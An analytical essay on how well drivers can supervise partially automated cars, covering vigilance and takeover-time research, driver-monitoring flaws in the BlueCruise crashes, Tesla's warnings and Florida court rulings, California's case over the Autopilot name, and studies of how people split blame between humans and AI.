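Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source of information that rarely changes. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

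Ruth was ten minutes past the half-hour limit. That limit may not apply exactly to driving, because a highway has bends and other traffic, while a gauge in a control room may not move all night.

Trust also grows with each success. Suppose Ruth's car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and she drives it 200 miles a week. On average she will wait about a year for the first mistake, and until then nothing bad happens when she looks away. Her trust is reasonable given what she has seen, but it makes her worse at supervising the car.

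Unused skills also decay, so an operator who was once experienced may be inexperienced by the time she has to take over. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Lack of practice was a serious problem for the co-pilots of Flight 447, who had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude. It is probably less serious for most drivers, because they still steer on some trips, but perhaps not for owners who let the car do 95% of their driving.

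A person who takes over also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up and sees a truck has to work out at once whether the next lane is free.

The alarm may come late or not at all, because a car can warn only about dangers it has detected. Ruth's car followed the old lines as if they were the right ones, so it detected no danger to warn about.

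Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. This rule is too strict for cars as it stands, because drivers of ordinary cars deal with sudden hazards all the time. But those drivers are already steering, and the experiments suggest that this helps.

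### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three Volvo test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Of the 76 drivers in the pooled result, 21 (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object.

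These drivers were still watching. According to the researchers, the drivers expected the car to deal with the object and did not realize in time that they had to act. The researchers recommend that designers either stop relying on drivers or make it unmistakable that the system only assists them.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared supervised driving with ordinary driving in a simulator. When the car was steering, drivers generally didn't look at hazards much later, but they took their first action significantly later and had less time left before a collision. When they drove themselves, most acted before they had to.

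The 28% may be too high for real roads. Some people who hit the garbage bag may have judged that it was not worth swerving to avoid, as a truck would be. People on a test track may also assume that nobody would let them get hurt. On the other hand, the participants had used the system for only half an hour, while an owner may have built up trust over months of trouble-free driving.

### The distance covered in a typical takeover

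Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time between a warning or a dangerous event and the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, with single conditions averaging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Conditions at Level 2 averaged 2.14 seconds. Conditions at any level in which drivers held a device such as a phone averaged 3.61 seconds.

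George McGee was driving at 62 miles an hour on Card Sound Road, a speed at which a car covers about 91 feet a second. The table adds 160 feet for a hard stop on a dry road.

| Takeover | Time to first response | Distance before the driver responds | Distance before the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at Level 2 | 2.14 seconds | 195 feet | 355 feet |
| Average of all conditions | 2.72 seconds | 247 feet | 407 feet |
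| Average with a handheld device | 3.61 seconds | 328 feet | 488 feet |

McGee's car displayed its last alert about 150 feet before the crash. An average Level 2 driver reacting to that alert would not have touched the brake before the car hit. UN rules give a driver using an automated lane-keeping system 10 seconds to take over. At the speed of McGee's car, a car travels about 910 feet in that time, which is enough for even a driver holding a phone to respond.

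These averages could mislead in either direction. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and they left out drivers who had to keep a hand on the wheel. Those drivers may respond faster. But a driver's first response is not always the right one, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest people take. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover in an experiment, and a real emergency is usually a driver's first.

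An alert helps the driver take over sooner, particularly if she can hear or feel it. Zhang and colleagues found that sound or vibration cut response time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual alert, although only a few studies tested this. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time. That is much larger than the 0.58-second reduction Zhang and colleagues found for having any alert, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

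Ruth had about one second to brake. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people braked after an average of 0.87 seconds, but they only had to respond to an obvious red stop sign. Someone who looks up from a radio to find a truck ahead will usually need longer, so any blame has to rest on Ruth's glance at the radio and not on her late braking.

The length of the glance matters. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (NTSB, 2026) discusses a simulator study of ordinary driving by Horrey and Wickens. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard and had more collisions, while those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had none. If Ruth's glance was short, she did something that drivers usually do without crashing.

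### Where drivers look when the car is steering

Studies on real roads show that many drivers watch the road less when automation is on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* recorded 16 Tesla owners on the highway and found that they looked down and at the centre screen more as soon as they switched Autopilot on. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

In vigilance research, attention fades against a person's will after a long, dull watch. A driver who looks away immediately has not had time to get tired, so she seems to be making a choice, or at least following a habit, and is easier to blame.

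Some drivers lose focus gradually. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that some may be "getting lulled into a false sense of security over time". A driver whose attention slips a little each week may stop watching without deciding to or noticing that she has.

Drivers who look away from the road more often do not necessarily crash more. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) treat the safety effects of this inattention as still unknown in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. A driver might look down mostly when the road is empty and look up when traffic builds. That would be a sensible way to supervise a car if it made mistakes only in traffic.

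### Twelve seconds in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was going about 75 miles an hour using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The road was straight and lit. According to the NTSB, the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds.

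The Ford's driver had been looking at the car's screen for directions to a charging station. A camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver supervising the automation never braked or steered. The NTSB found that he had "adequate opportunity" to see the Honda and start to avoid it. It reached this finding partly because the driver of a car ahead of him had swerved around the Honda in time. But she was presumably steering for herself, so her success shows that an attentive driver could avoid the Honda and doesn't quite show that a supervisor could.

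Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, because cars might otherwise brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The speed limit on that road was 70. The NTSB thought the driver understood the system's limitations, but he probably did not learn this one from the owner's manual, which did not specifically mention it.

### Whether monitoring the driver helps

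BlueCruise was supposed to catch this kind of inattention. Its camera tracked the driver's gaze, and the car alerted him when he looked away from the road for more than five seconds straight. It did so twice in the half-minute before the San Antonio crash, the second time eight seconds before impact. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could keep looking away for 4.8 seconds at a time, watching the road only 4% of the time, and never trigger an alert. At 75 miles an hour, he would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

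In a second BlueCruise crash, eight days later in Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before impact, but she was probably looking at a phone she was holding at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had a man sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone, the system classified his gaze as being on the windshield every time.

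Both faults look fixable. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system detect short distractions that add up over time and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already requires cars to detect repeated glances away to earn its top ratings. The Insurance Institute rated such safeguards in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. No system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each.

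*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence on whether monitoring drivers changes their behaviour. The researchers lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. If the car detected no force on the steering wheel, it flashed a silent message, then chimed, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

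The drivers learned to respond faster. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of alerts per mile on Autopilot that went beyond the silent message fell by 64%, and lockouts fell from nine to one. But the drivers also seem to have learned how much inattention the system allowed. The silent messages became 26% more frequent, and the drivers spent more time looking away and doing other things. In the seconds around those messages, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points.

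The study was small, covering one car and 14 drivers, 12 of them men. The silent message was also a crude measure of inattention, because about half the time it appeared, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Still, the results suggest that drivers adapt to whatever a system enforces, so they might also have adapted if the car had enforced something closer to real attention.

Monitoring is less help to drivers like those in Volvo's experiments, who hit the object with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They might benefit more from a design, used in some cars, that lets the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. In the Insurance Institute's survey, described in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their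 hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. They might behave differently in an actual emergency.

### The takeovers nobody investigates

Crash reports make supervisors look worse than they are because they leave out the mistakes that supervisors catch. Suppose drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 mistakes their cars make. Investigators will study the one that drivers missed, and someone who read only their reports would conclude that people cannot supervise cars.

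Drivers routinely take over. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) studied people who switched Autopilot off themselves in everyday use. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla drivers, one of whom found Full Self-Driving Beta "really easy" to take over from because, with hands on the wheel, any jerk of the steering switched it off. Even in Volvo's experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object.

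These successes can count against a driver who crashes. If nearly everyone catches a certain kind of mistake by the car, a driver who misses it was probably careless, but if half of all attentive drivers miss it, she probably wasn't. A jury would therefore need to know how often drivers catch the particular mistake, such as following old lines in a work zone. A high success rate for easy mistakes, like drifting slowly towards the edge of a lane, wouldn't help much in judging Ruth.

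Drivers also differ a great deal, so an average across all of them describes any one driver poorly. One of Mueller's 14 drivers had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and ten had none.

### When difficulty is an excuse

The NTSB wrote that decades of research have shown people to be "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks", and in the same report it found that the San Antonio driver could have seen the Honda and reacted. Watching a car steer itself for months is hard for most people, but this man could still have looked at the road for more than one of his last five seconds.

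A person supervising automation is fully excused for not stepping in only if it was impossible to do so in time. Ruth would have had that excuse if she had been watching and the car had swerved at the last moment. Difficulty is a weaker excuse, because people can often do hard things and a driver can switch the system off.

The difficulty of stepping in is a stronger reason to blame the maker than to excuse the driver. Suppose 1,000 drivers encounter a stationary object in conditions like those of Volvo's experiments, and 28% of them hit it. Each driver had a 72% chance of avoiding it, so none of them can say that the task was impossible. But the maker could predict about 280 crashes before it sold any cars.

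The same figure also partly excuses the individual driver, because when more than a quarter of drivers with their eyes on the road fail to step in in time, such a failure is weak evidence of carelessness. A driver who watched the road, saw the truck and realised a second too late that her car would not stop for it deserves little blame.

Ruth's case falls between hers and the San Antonio driver's. Most people could not have braked within the last second, but they could have kept their eyes on the road. Ruth is more to blame if she glanced away for five seconds than if she did so for one.

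Investigators often cannot find out where a driver was looking or how long a hazard was visible. The camera module in the San Antonio car stored only five seconds of the driver's gaze, and the module that recorded what the car had detected failed to capture the crash. In the Philadelphia crash, the detection module stored two seconds. A car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the Ford reached them, and the NTSB could not establish how long they had then been in plain view. If it was only two seconds, even a sober driver going as fast as the Ford, 72 miles an hour, would probably have hit them. The Ford's driver would still be badly at fault, because she had been drinking and the speed limit was 45. But whether a sober driver at the speed limit would have had any chance to stop could depend on how long the vehicles were visible.

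## Whether warnings and driver agreements shift responsibility

A maker that knows people are bad at watching automation can still reply that it told them to watch. Suppose Ruth's car came with the messages Tesla gave customers around 2019. By the time she reached the work zone, she would have agreed to pay attention and been told in the manual not to use automatic steering there. How far this shifts responsibility from the maker to Ruth depends on the content of each message, when she saw it and who is suing.

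### What the driver is told

Drivers first learn about a system from the company's marketing. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), but no car Tesla was selling could do that.

A customer's decision not to buy a feature can also count against him. Jeremy Banner, a software engineer, died when his Tesla Model 3 drove under a truck's trailer in Florida. He had bought Enhanced Autopilot but turned down the option that promised full self-driving once it became available. Tesla pointed to that choice in court, according to Judge Kuntz's (2025) appeal court opinion in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*.

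Before using automatic steering for the first time, Banner had to accept a user agreement and acknowledge an on-screen message. The message said that the feature "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and that he should keep his hands on the wheel. It also said that Tesla had designed the feature for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic, and that he should not use it where lane markings were "absent, faded or ambiguous". The warning about lane markings describes Ruth's work zone almost perfectly, but she would have accepted it once, in a parked car, perhaps a year before she encountered the old lane lines.

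Each time the driver switched on the automated steering, the car displayed a shorter request to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Someone who switches it on twice a day sees the request more than 700 times a year, nearly always before an uneventful trip.

The manual had the most detailed warnings. The 2019 Model S manual, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida quotes at length in *Benavides*, told drivers not to use automatic steering on city streets, in construction zones or near pedestrians. It also warned that above 50 miles an hour the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle that came into view when the car ahead moved away, which is close to the situation in Volvo's experiments. Ford's BlueCruise manual did not specifically mention that the system would not slow for stationary vehicles at highway speeds.

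The last kind of warning is an alert during the drive. It can reach the driver when she needs it, but only if it sounds. George McGee heard five alerts on the drive that ended in his crash, but none for the stop sign or the parked Tahoe.

Tesla's current wording is similar. In the US manual for the Model Y, as quoted by the car-review site Edmunds, Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised) "a hands-on feature that requires you to pay attention to the road". In release notes reproduced by Teslascope, it tells owners that the system "can drive your Tesla almost anywhere" and, four sentences later, "Do not become complacent." The claim about what the system can do may be accurate, but it makes the warning harder to follow.

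### What a warning can do in court

A good warning can defeat a claim for failure to warn. In Florida, the warning must make the possible harm apparent and be strong enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule before the *Benavides* trial that its warnings met this standard, but she refused. The messages on the car's screen told the driver what to do but not that he or someone else could die if he didn't do it. Under Florida law that made them closer to instructions than warnings. The rule is useful even though any adult knows what can happen when nobody is controlling a car, because a message that mentions death is harder to treat as a formality.

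The manual repeatedly mentioned death, and Bloom thought its warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". McGee had never read them, which would normally have ended this part of the claim. In Florida, the wording of a warning cannot have caused an injury if the intended reader never read it, unless the maker is to blame for his not reading it. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings testified that the electronic manual was hard to get at through the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee hadn't read it.

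This was generous to the plaintiffs. McGee knew that the car had a manual, and he did not say that he had looked for the warnings and given up. He also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read them. The plaintiffs took this to mean that the warnings were too weak, but it could equally mean that no wording would have made a difference.

Tesla's more basic argument was that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people would find it obvious that they could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which seems the better question. She compared McGee to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes his first mate can safely take the helm.

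Even a perfect warning would not have ended the case, because the plaintiffs also claimed that the car's design was defective. A maker can be liable for a defective design even if everything in its manual is true. The manual still matters to a design claim, because an ordinary buyer has less reason to expect a car to brake for a parked truck if the maker has clearly told her that it may not. But the manual can also be used against the maker. Tesla's instruction not to use the feature on city streets is good evidence that Tesla knew it was unsuitable for them.

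### Two Florida rulings

Four months before Bloom's order, a Florida appeal court took a much more favourable view of Tesla's warnings in a case over Banner's crash. About ten seconds before the crash, Banner set the cruise control to 69 miles an hour, 14 over the limit, and switched on automatic steering. A truck turning left across the highway allegedly ran a stop sign. The car did not brake, and it detected no input from Banner in the last eight seconds.

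The trial judge allowed his estate to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had not adequately warned drivers that the system could fail to detect cross-traffic. The appeal court reversed that decision. Kuntz explains that the estate had to show negligence equivalent to manslaughter, but Tesla had met industry standards and had "repeatedly warned against misuse of the features".

| | *Tesla v. Banner* | *Benavides v. Tesla* |
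|---|---|---|
| Court | Florida appeal court, February 2025 | Federal trial court, June 2025 |
| Victims | The driver | Two bystanders |
| Question about the warnings | Did they help to show that Tesla was not reckless? | Could a reasonable jury find them inadequate? |
| Answer | Yes, because Tesla warned repeatedly and followed industry practice | Yes, because the screen messages omitted the danger and the manual may have been hard to reach |
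| Result | No claim for punitive damages | The warning claim went to the jury |

The two rulings are compatible on the warnings. A company can warn drivers often enough to show that it was not indifferent to their lives and still word the warnings badly. The rulings are harder to reconcile on punitive damages, which Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to seek. She noted that the estate in *Banner* was still drafting its claim, so the court in that case had a smaller record.

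Neither ruling settles whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. The *Banner* court did not have to decide whether the estate could win ordinary compensation, and Bloom decided only that a jury should hear the argument. The jury's verdict against Tesla does not show how much the warnings contributed to it.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn, that it had warned extensively, and that a lack of warnings did not cause the crash. It also argued that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked support in the evidence. If the appeal court accepts that reasoning and rejects the warning claim, the plaintiffs could lose their whole verdict even if their design claim is sound.

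### People who never agreed

Ruth's agreement with the maker cannot waive the road worker's rights, because he never accepted the terms on her screen. He can sue the maker over the car's design, and Florida courts also let bystanders sue over warnings that a maker should have given to someone else. Bloom cites a case in which a woman sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace that mixing the paint could harm people nearby.

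The rule about unread warnings comes from the same case, and it can be hard on bystanders. If Ruth never opened the manual, the worker may lose his claim that its wording was inadequate, even though he had no way to make her read it.

The agreement can also cost him money indirectly. Suppose again that he has lost $1,000,000 and that Ruth can pay only $100,000. If the jury puts 40% of the fault on the maker, he collects $500,000. Suppose the maker's lawyer then shows the jury the screen on which Ruth promised to stay alert, and the jury lowers the maker's share to 20%. He now collects $300,000, which is $200,000 less, even though he never saw Ruth's promise and it did not bind him.

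Ruth's promise is fair evidence against her because it shows that she knew her job, or at least had a good chance to know it. But it is poor evidence that she could do the job. If 28% of attentive drivers hit an obstacle in a certain situation, making them all tap "accept" beforehand won't change their reaction times.

### Why engineers put warnings last

Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they guard against it, and they rely on warnings only for any remaining danger. For example, a factory owner should fill a hole in the floor, or put a railing around it if the hole has to be there. A sign that reads "Beware of the hole" is the worst of the three options because it protects only people who read it, remember it and act on it.

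Suppose a car's manual restricts a steering feature to highways, but drivers can switch it on anywhere. The maker could remove most of the hazard by using the car's location to disable the feature on other roads, guard against it by checking more strictly on those roads that the driver is watching, or rely on the manual. Suppose also that 400 of 1,000 owners read the relevant page, 300 of them remember it and 200 obey it. The other 800 would keep using the feature on county roads, whereas a location limit would stop nearly all 1,000 owners from doing so.

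Warnings are easy to add, and some hazards have no better remedy. A car cannot identify every work zone, so telling drivers to take over in one is reasonable. Map-based limits will also sometimes switch the feature off on roads where it would have worked well. The engineers' ranking therefore means that a maker should have a reason for warning about a hazard it could have removed, but it does not prove that every maker must restrict its system.

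NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road, according to Bloom's order. Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023 but still did not limit the feature to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA later opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how far the recalled cars had driven, but it shows that the recall did not end the problem.

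### What the marketing taught drivers

Drivers learn about their cars from advertisements, product names and the news as well as from manuals. NHTSA found the name Autopilot misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and noted that other makers generally chose more modest words, such as "assist".

Elon Musk's claims went well beyond the name. In 2017 he said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. Two days before McGee's crash in 2019, he compared a human who intervenes in the driving to an elevator operator with a big lever, whom nobody would now want. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which represented Tesla in *Banner*, calls the company's claims about Autopilot's future "aspirational statements" that "have since proven true". The claim about sleeping has not proven true, since Tesla still tells its customers to watch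 the road.

There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's statements, but Bloom thought they still mattered because the test for an obvious danger is what an average consumer would think. If a company has spent years telling the public that its cars drive more safely than people do, it has a weaker case that trusting the cars is an obvious danger.

Musk has also contradicted the warnings about phones. On 4 December 2025, an X user asked him whether drivers could text while using the latest version of Full Self-Driving. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to Fortune (2025), which added that safety experts consider this illegal. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) explains that the car would not warn these drivers or lock them out of the system, but that Tesla was not accepting liability for what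 happened.

A driver who texts in traffic after Tesla's chief executive said she could is still mostly to blame if she hits someone. She can look up the law, and the manual tells her to watch the road and keep her hands on the wheel. But Tesla would struggle to rely on the manual against her. Its chief executive told her she could text, and the car let her do it without an alert, both of which teach drivers that the written warnings are not meant seriously.

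### California's case over the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, challenged Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" at a five-day hearing in July 2025. Tesla argued that the department had known about the names for years, but the administrative judge found both misleading and unlawful. The judge wrote that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted by Electrek (2026).

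The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada.

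Tesla sued to have the decision overturned on 13 February 2026, four days before the department confirmed that the company had complied. According to EVMagz, Tesla argues that the department never proved that consumers believed the cars could drive without supervision.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving advertising, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

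The appeals court's reason was about who saw the statement, not whether it was true. California's finding shows that a regulator thought the names were likely to mislead people, but it doesn't show that the names misled any particular driver who crashed.

### Drivers who misunderstand and drivers who don't care

Carmakers can reply that many drivers understand the limits and ignore them. McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job. Banner was technically minded and rebuilt his own cars. Cummings thought the name and the messages confused people, but she conceded that she had no scientific study or empirical data showing that they did.

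Tesla once commissioned a survey in Germany about possible confusion over Autopilot. Of 675 drivers, 47 (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number, though Tesla could fairly answer that 93% did not make that mistake. At that rate, a maker with a million customers would have 70,000 who think the car drives itself and may see no reason to watch the road.

McGee knew that his car could not drive itself, so he would have been among the 628 survey respondents who gave no cause for concern. His mistake was to think it would stop for a parked car. A question about whether the car is self-driving can't detect that kind of mistake, which may be much more common.

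A better survey would ask owners what their car would do in particular situations, such as whether it would stop for a truck parked across the lane when traveling at 60 miles an hour, or follow old lane lines in a work zone. Researchers could then compare the answers with recordings of where the same people look while the system is on. If those who expect the car to stop look away far more than those who don't, misunderstanding is probably a large part of the problem. If both groups look away equally often, most of them are either ignoring what they know or failing to stay attentive.

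An experiment would be better still, because careless drivers may also be less likely to learn how their cars work. A maker could show half of its new customers a two-minute demonstration of the car failing to stop, give the other half the usual screen to accept, and compare how much each group watched the road. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in the United States and Canada, but that change can't replace an experiment because the company withdrew the feature too.

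Some drivers fit neither description, such as those in Volvo's experiments who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. A driver can know that her car may not stop for a truck, see one ahead, and still expect the car to stop because it always has.

The answer greatly affects how much we blame a driver, because a misunderstanding that the maker encouraged is a partial excuse, while disregard is not. If drivers crash because they ignore warnings that they understand, the maker has a good defense against the charge that it misled them, but it can no longer claim that warning them was enough. McGee had already had 23 strikeouts, so one more message on the screen was unlikely to change his habits.

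## Whether people blame the human more than the machine

Elish used a handful of accidents to argue that people put too much blame on the nearest human. Researchers can test this by giving people made-up accident stories that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a computer was driving.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies conducted in the United States. Participants read about a car with two drivers, one who drove and one who watched and was meant to step in after a mistake. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the main story, the car is heading for a pedestrian, neither driver steers away, and the pedestrian dies. Participants then rated how blameworthy each driver was from 0 to 100. In the first three studies, they also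 rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the figures below combine the two ratings.

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | The car could hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | The same kind of mock article | 2.6 points |

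The human got more blame every time, but the gap was smallest in Study 5, the largest and most representative study. The human scored roughly 68 and the machine 66. Divided in that proportion, 51% of the fault would fall on the human and 49% on the machine. Study 4 had the same set-up but recruited its participants from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks. Much of its larger gap may therefore come from the kind of people who answer such surveys.

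In another story, only the supervisor makes a mistake, steering a car that was on a safe course into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake. In Study 1, making the mistake added 64 points of blame, while being human added about 2, which was not a reliable difference. So people did not simply prefer to blame humans.

People blamed the machine less when a human was there to share the blame, much as Elish would expect. In Study 2, the car or its maker received a blame score of 75.6 when a fully automated car killed the pedestrian, but 59.5 when a human had been supervising.

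Elish's idea is about supervisors, however, and the human in these studies got extra blame both for driving badly and for supervising badly. People may just expect more of a human than of a machine. Also, nothing in the main story suggested that the human had too little time to react.

### Drivers who had little chance to step in

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, looked at whether people consider a driver's ability when assigning blame. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of 238. In the story given to participants, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and tells the driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

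Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was paying full attention, looking for a podcast for a few seconds, reading the news for a few minutes, letting their mind wander briefly to dinner, or letting it wander more completely to holiday plans. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and its maker, each from 0 to 100.

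The researchers estimated that Robyn got about 65 more points of blame than the car and 56 more than its maker, and the gap was much the same when Robyn had been paying full attention. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but those who rated Robyn as less able did not assign less blame. Robyn also got about as much blame for an involuntarily wandering mind as for choosing to look for a podcast.

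The study is weaker evidence that people ignore ability altogether. Distraction made Robyn less able to take over, which may have reduced blame, but staying alert was Robyn's job, so being distracted may also have added blame, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A cleaner experiment would keep Robyn attentive and vary the warning time from one second to ten. Most participants also had little experience of the task, since 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a partly automated car.

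### Loan officers, doctors and drone supervisors

The pattern also appears in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee and a teammate who process loans and make a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way. The story did not show which of them was at fault. The teammate was an AI in some versions and another human in others.

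Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame. The best explanation the researchers found was that participants saw the AI as less free to make its own decisions. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

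In medicine, people can judge a doctor more harshly when an AI catches something the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist is sued for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it.

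This radiologist is not in a moral crumple zone, because the AI's warning was correct. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning has less of an excuse than one who never had a warning, just as Ruth would have had less of an excuse if her car had sounded an alarm. But jurors judge the dismissal in hindsight, knowing that the warning was correct. If the AI flags 100 scans and only ten of the patients are bleeding, a radiologist who dismisses one of the flags will usually be right, but the jury will hear only about a case where the dismissal was wrong.

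A follow-up from 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist had disagreed, and the patient had suffered brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (53%) thought so.

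A second reading is some evidence of care, so the difference in blame is not irrational. But the hospital may set the routine. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers said the findings matter to anyone deciding "whether to direct your doctors to follow a certain workflow". A radiologist whose employer allowed time for only one reading would get more blame because of the employer's choice, which is much closer to what Elish described.

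Rejecting an AI's advice looks worse than following it, even when the advice was not clearly right. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier American experiment with 1,202 US adults and added German adults and German physicians. In the scenario, an AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the cancer patient is harmed after chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

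| US adults' average rating | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, people rated the doctor about 0.4 points more favourably when the AI agreed. This effect is small, and every average rating was favourable, but the effect still gives doctors a reason to go along with an AI they are supposed to check.

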